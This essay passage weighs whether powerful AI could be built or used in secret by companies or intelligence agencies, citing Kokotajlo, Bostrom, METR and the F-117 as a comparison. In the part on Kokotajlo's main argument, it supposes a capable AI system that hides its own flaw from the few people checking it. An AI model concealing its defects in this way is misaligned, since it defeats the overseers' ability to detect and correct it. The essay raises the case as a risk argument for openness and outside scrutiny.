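Kokotajlo thinks secrecy will be the default. He guessed in 2025 that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it, and he expects companies to hide the most powerful systems for longer. Their leaders would fear that disclosure would lead to public protest, make rivals speed up and bring government intervention, and they could meanwhile use the system to build better ones. He could reply to the argument from obsolescence that a company whose AI speeds up its research might extend its lead instead of losing it.

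A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* doubted that a lead in AI could be kept secret. To the commenter, such a lead seemed to require a sudden jump in ability, and they expected steady acceleration instead. A system that good would also be worth a great deal on the market, which would attract investment and many competitors. This is a good argument against a secret lasting years, but a weaker one against a secret lasting months, because a company might eventually earn more by using the system for research than by selling access to it immediately.

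Kokotajlo conceded that a developer could hardly hide AGI if training it required learning from millions of customers, but he did not expect this to be necessary.

His main argument is that secret development would be dangerous because only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking that the system did what its makers intended. If a very capable system were flawed in a way that made it hide the flaw, one missed case could cause a disaster. Even a system that worked perfectly would give the same small group unprecedented power over everyone else. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticises current safety tests on related grounds. Testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys, which mainly endanger the buyer, but an AI model can do harm while its developer is still using it internally.

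Kokotajlo wants companies to promise not to develop AGI in secret, and wants them to report enough to make breaking that promise difficult. They would publish their internal models' best scores once these passed a certain level, and explain publicly why they believed the models were safe. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model in internal use. Employees could publicly criticise the company's safety explanation without asking permission.

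The usual objection to openness is that it helps competitors. Bostrom imagined a company that needed six extra months to make a finished AI system safe. With a long lead, the company could take the extra time, but in a close race it might have to choose between safety and staying ahead. Kokotajlo used to share this worry. He changed his mind because he now thinks rivals are already racing as hard as they can, and because he expects the Chinese government to learn about the system by spying. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, which hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

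That reply applies better to China than to smaller American companies, which do not have intelligence services. These companies might learn for the first time that a particular approach had succeeded, which is the kind of help to rivals that Brown's critics feared in 1980. Kokotajlo thinks this risk would be worth taking to have 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower examining the system's safety.

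Bostrom and Kokotajlo disagree less than they first appear to, because both distinguish between kinds of openness. Bostrom's worry about a close race mainly concerns publishing methods and code. He thinks openness about what AI can do would help society prepare, though it might also intensify the race. Kokotajlo would keep weights away from terrorists but tell the public what the models can do. In the terms used for the F-117, a company would give up the possession secret and much of the performance secret but keep most of the design secret. The Air Force kept all three while the F-117 was unacknowledged.

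Bostrom and Kokotajlo expect governments to affect secrecy in different ways. Bostrom argued that openness about capabilities would make it easier for a government to see when and where to take over a leading project, which gives a company that fears a takeover a reason to hide its progress. Kokotajlo instead expects company leaders to tell the White House early. In his view, officials who already knew about the project would treat a whistleblower as a traitor, while officials who had not been told might shut it down. If he is right, a company's secret project would soon become work done for a government, and such projects meet more of the conditions for lasting secrecy.

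### Where quiet use could last

An intelligence agency has the best chance of using AI for years without acknowledging it. A few hundred analysts could use a model to translate intercepted messages and pick out the important ones. Their computers would fit in a site that draws less than 10 megawatts or in a rented part of a known data centre. Anyone who revealed the work would risk prison. The model's findings would go into reports that looked like any other intelligence, so a target who learned that the agency had found something could blame an informer or a careless phone call.

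However, a hidden AI capability might be a very small secret. Everyone expects intelligence agencies to use AI, and if an agency's model is no better than those on sale, the agency is hiding little more than the fact that it bought one. To match the F-117, it would need a model well ahead of what the public could use. A government is unlikely to maintain that lead on its own for five years, because companies own most of the advanced chips and employ many of the best researchers.

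The agency could get around this by working with a company. The company might give it each new model several months before release, or a version with abilities withheld from other customers. No single model would have to stay secret for long, because the agency would move to the next one as the public caught up. It could stay a few months ahead for many years without acknowledging its lead. Outsiders would find the arrangement hard to detect, since the company would have ordinary commercial reasons for its staff, chips and data centres.

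A company could use a hidden model in its own research, perhaps to design better chips or medicines, and present the results as the work of its staff, which would be partly true. But the more the model achieved, the more people would ask how the company was doing it. To avoid such questions, the company would have to delay some results or give up their benefits.

Codebreaking would give a government the strongest reason for silence. If it used AI to break a cipher that its targets still trusted, even admitting that this was possible could lead them to change the cipher, and the government would lose its advantage. The F-117 is a poor comparison because its usefulness did not depend on hiding that such an aircraft was possible. The government also couldn't assume that only it knew of the weakness, since Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in existing encryption. A rival government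 that found the same weakness would have its own reason to keep quiet and use it. The public could then remain unaware even though several governments knew, until someone who had found the weakness decided it was better to fix it than to exploit it.
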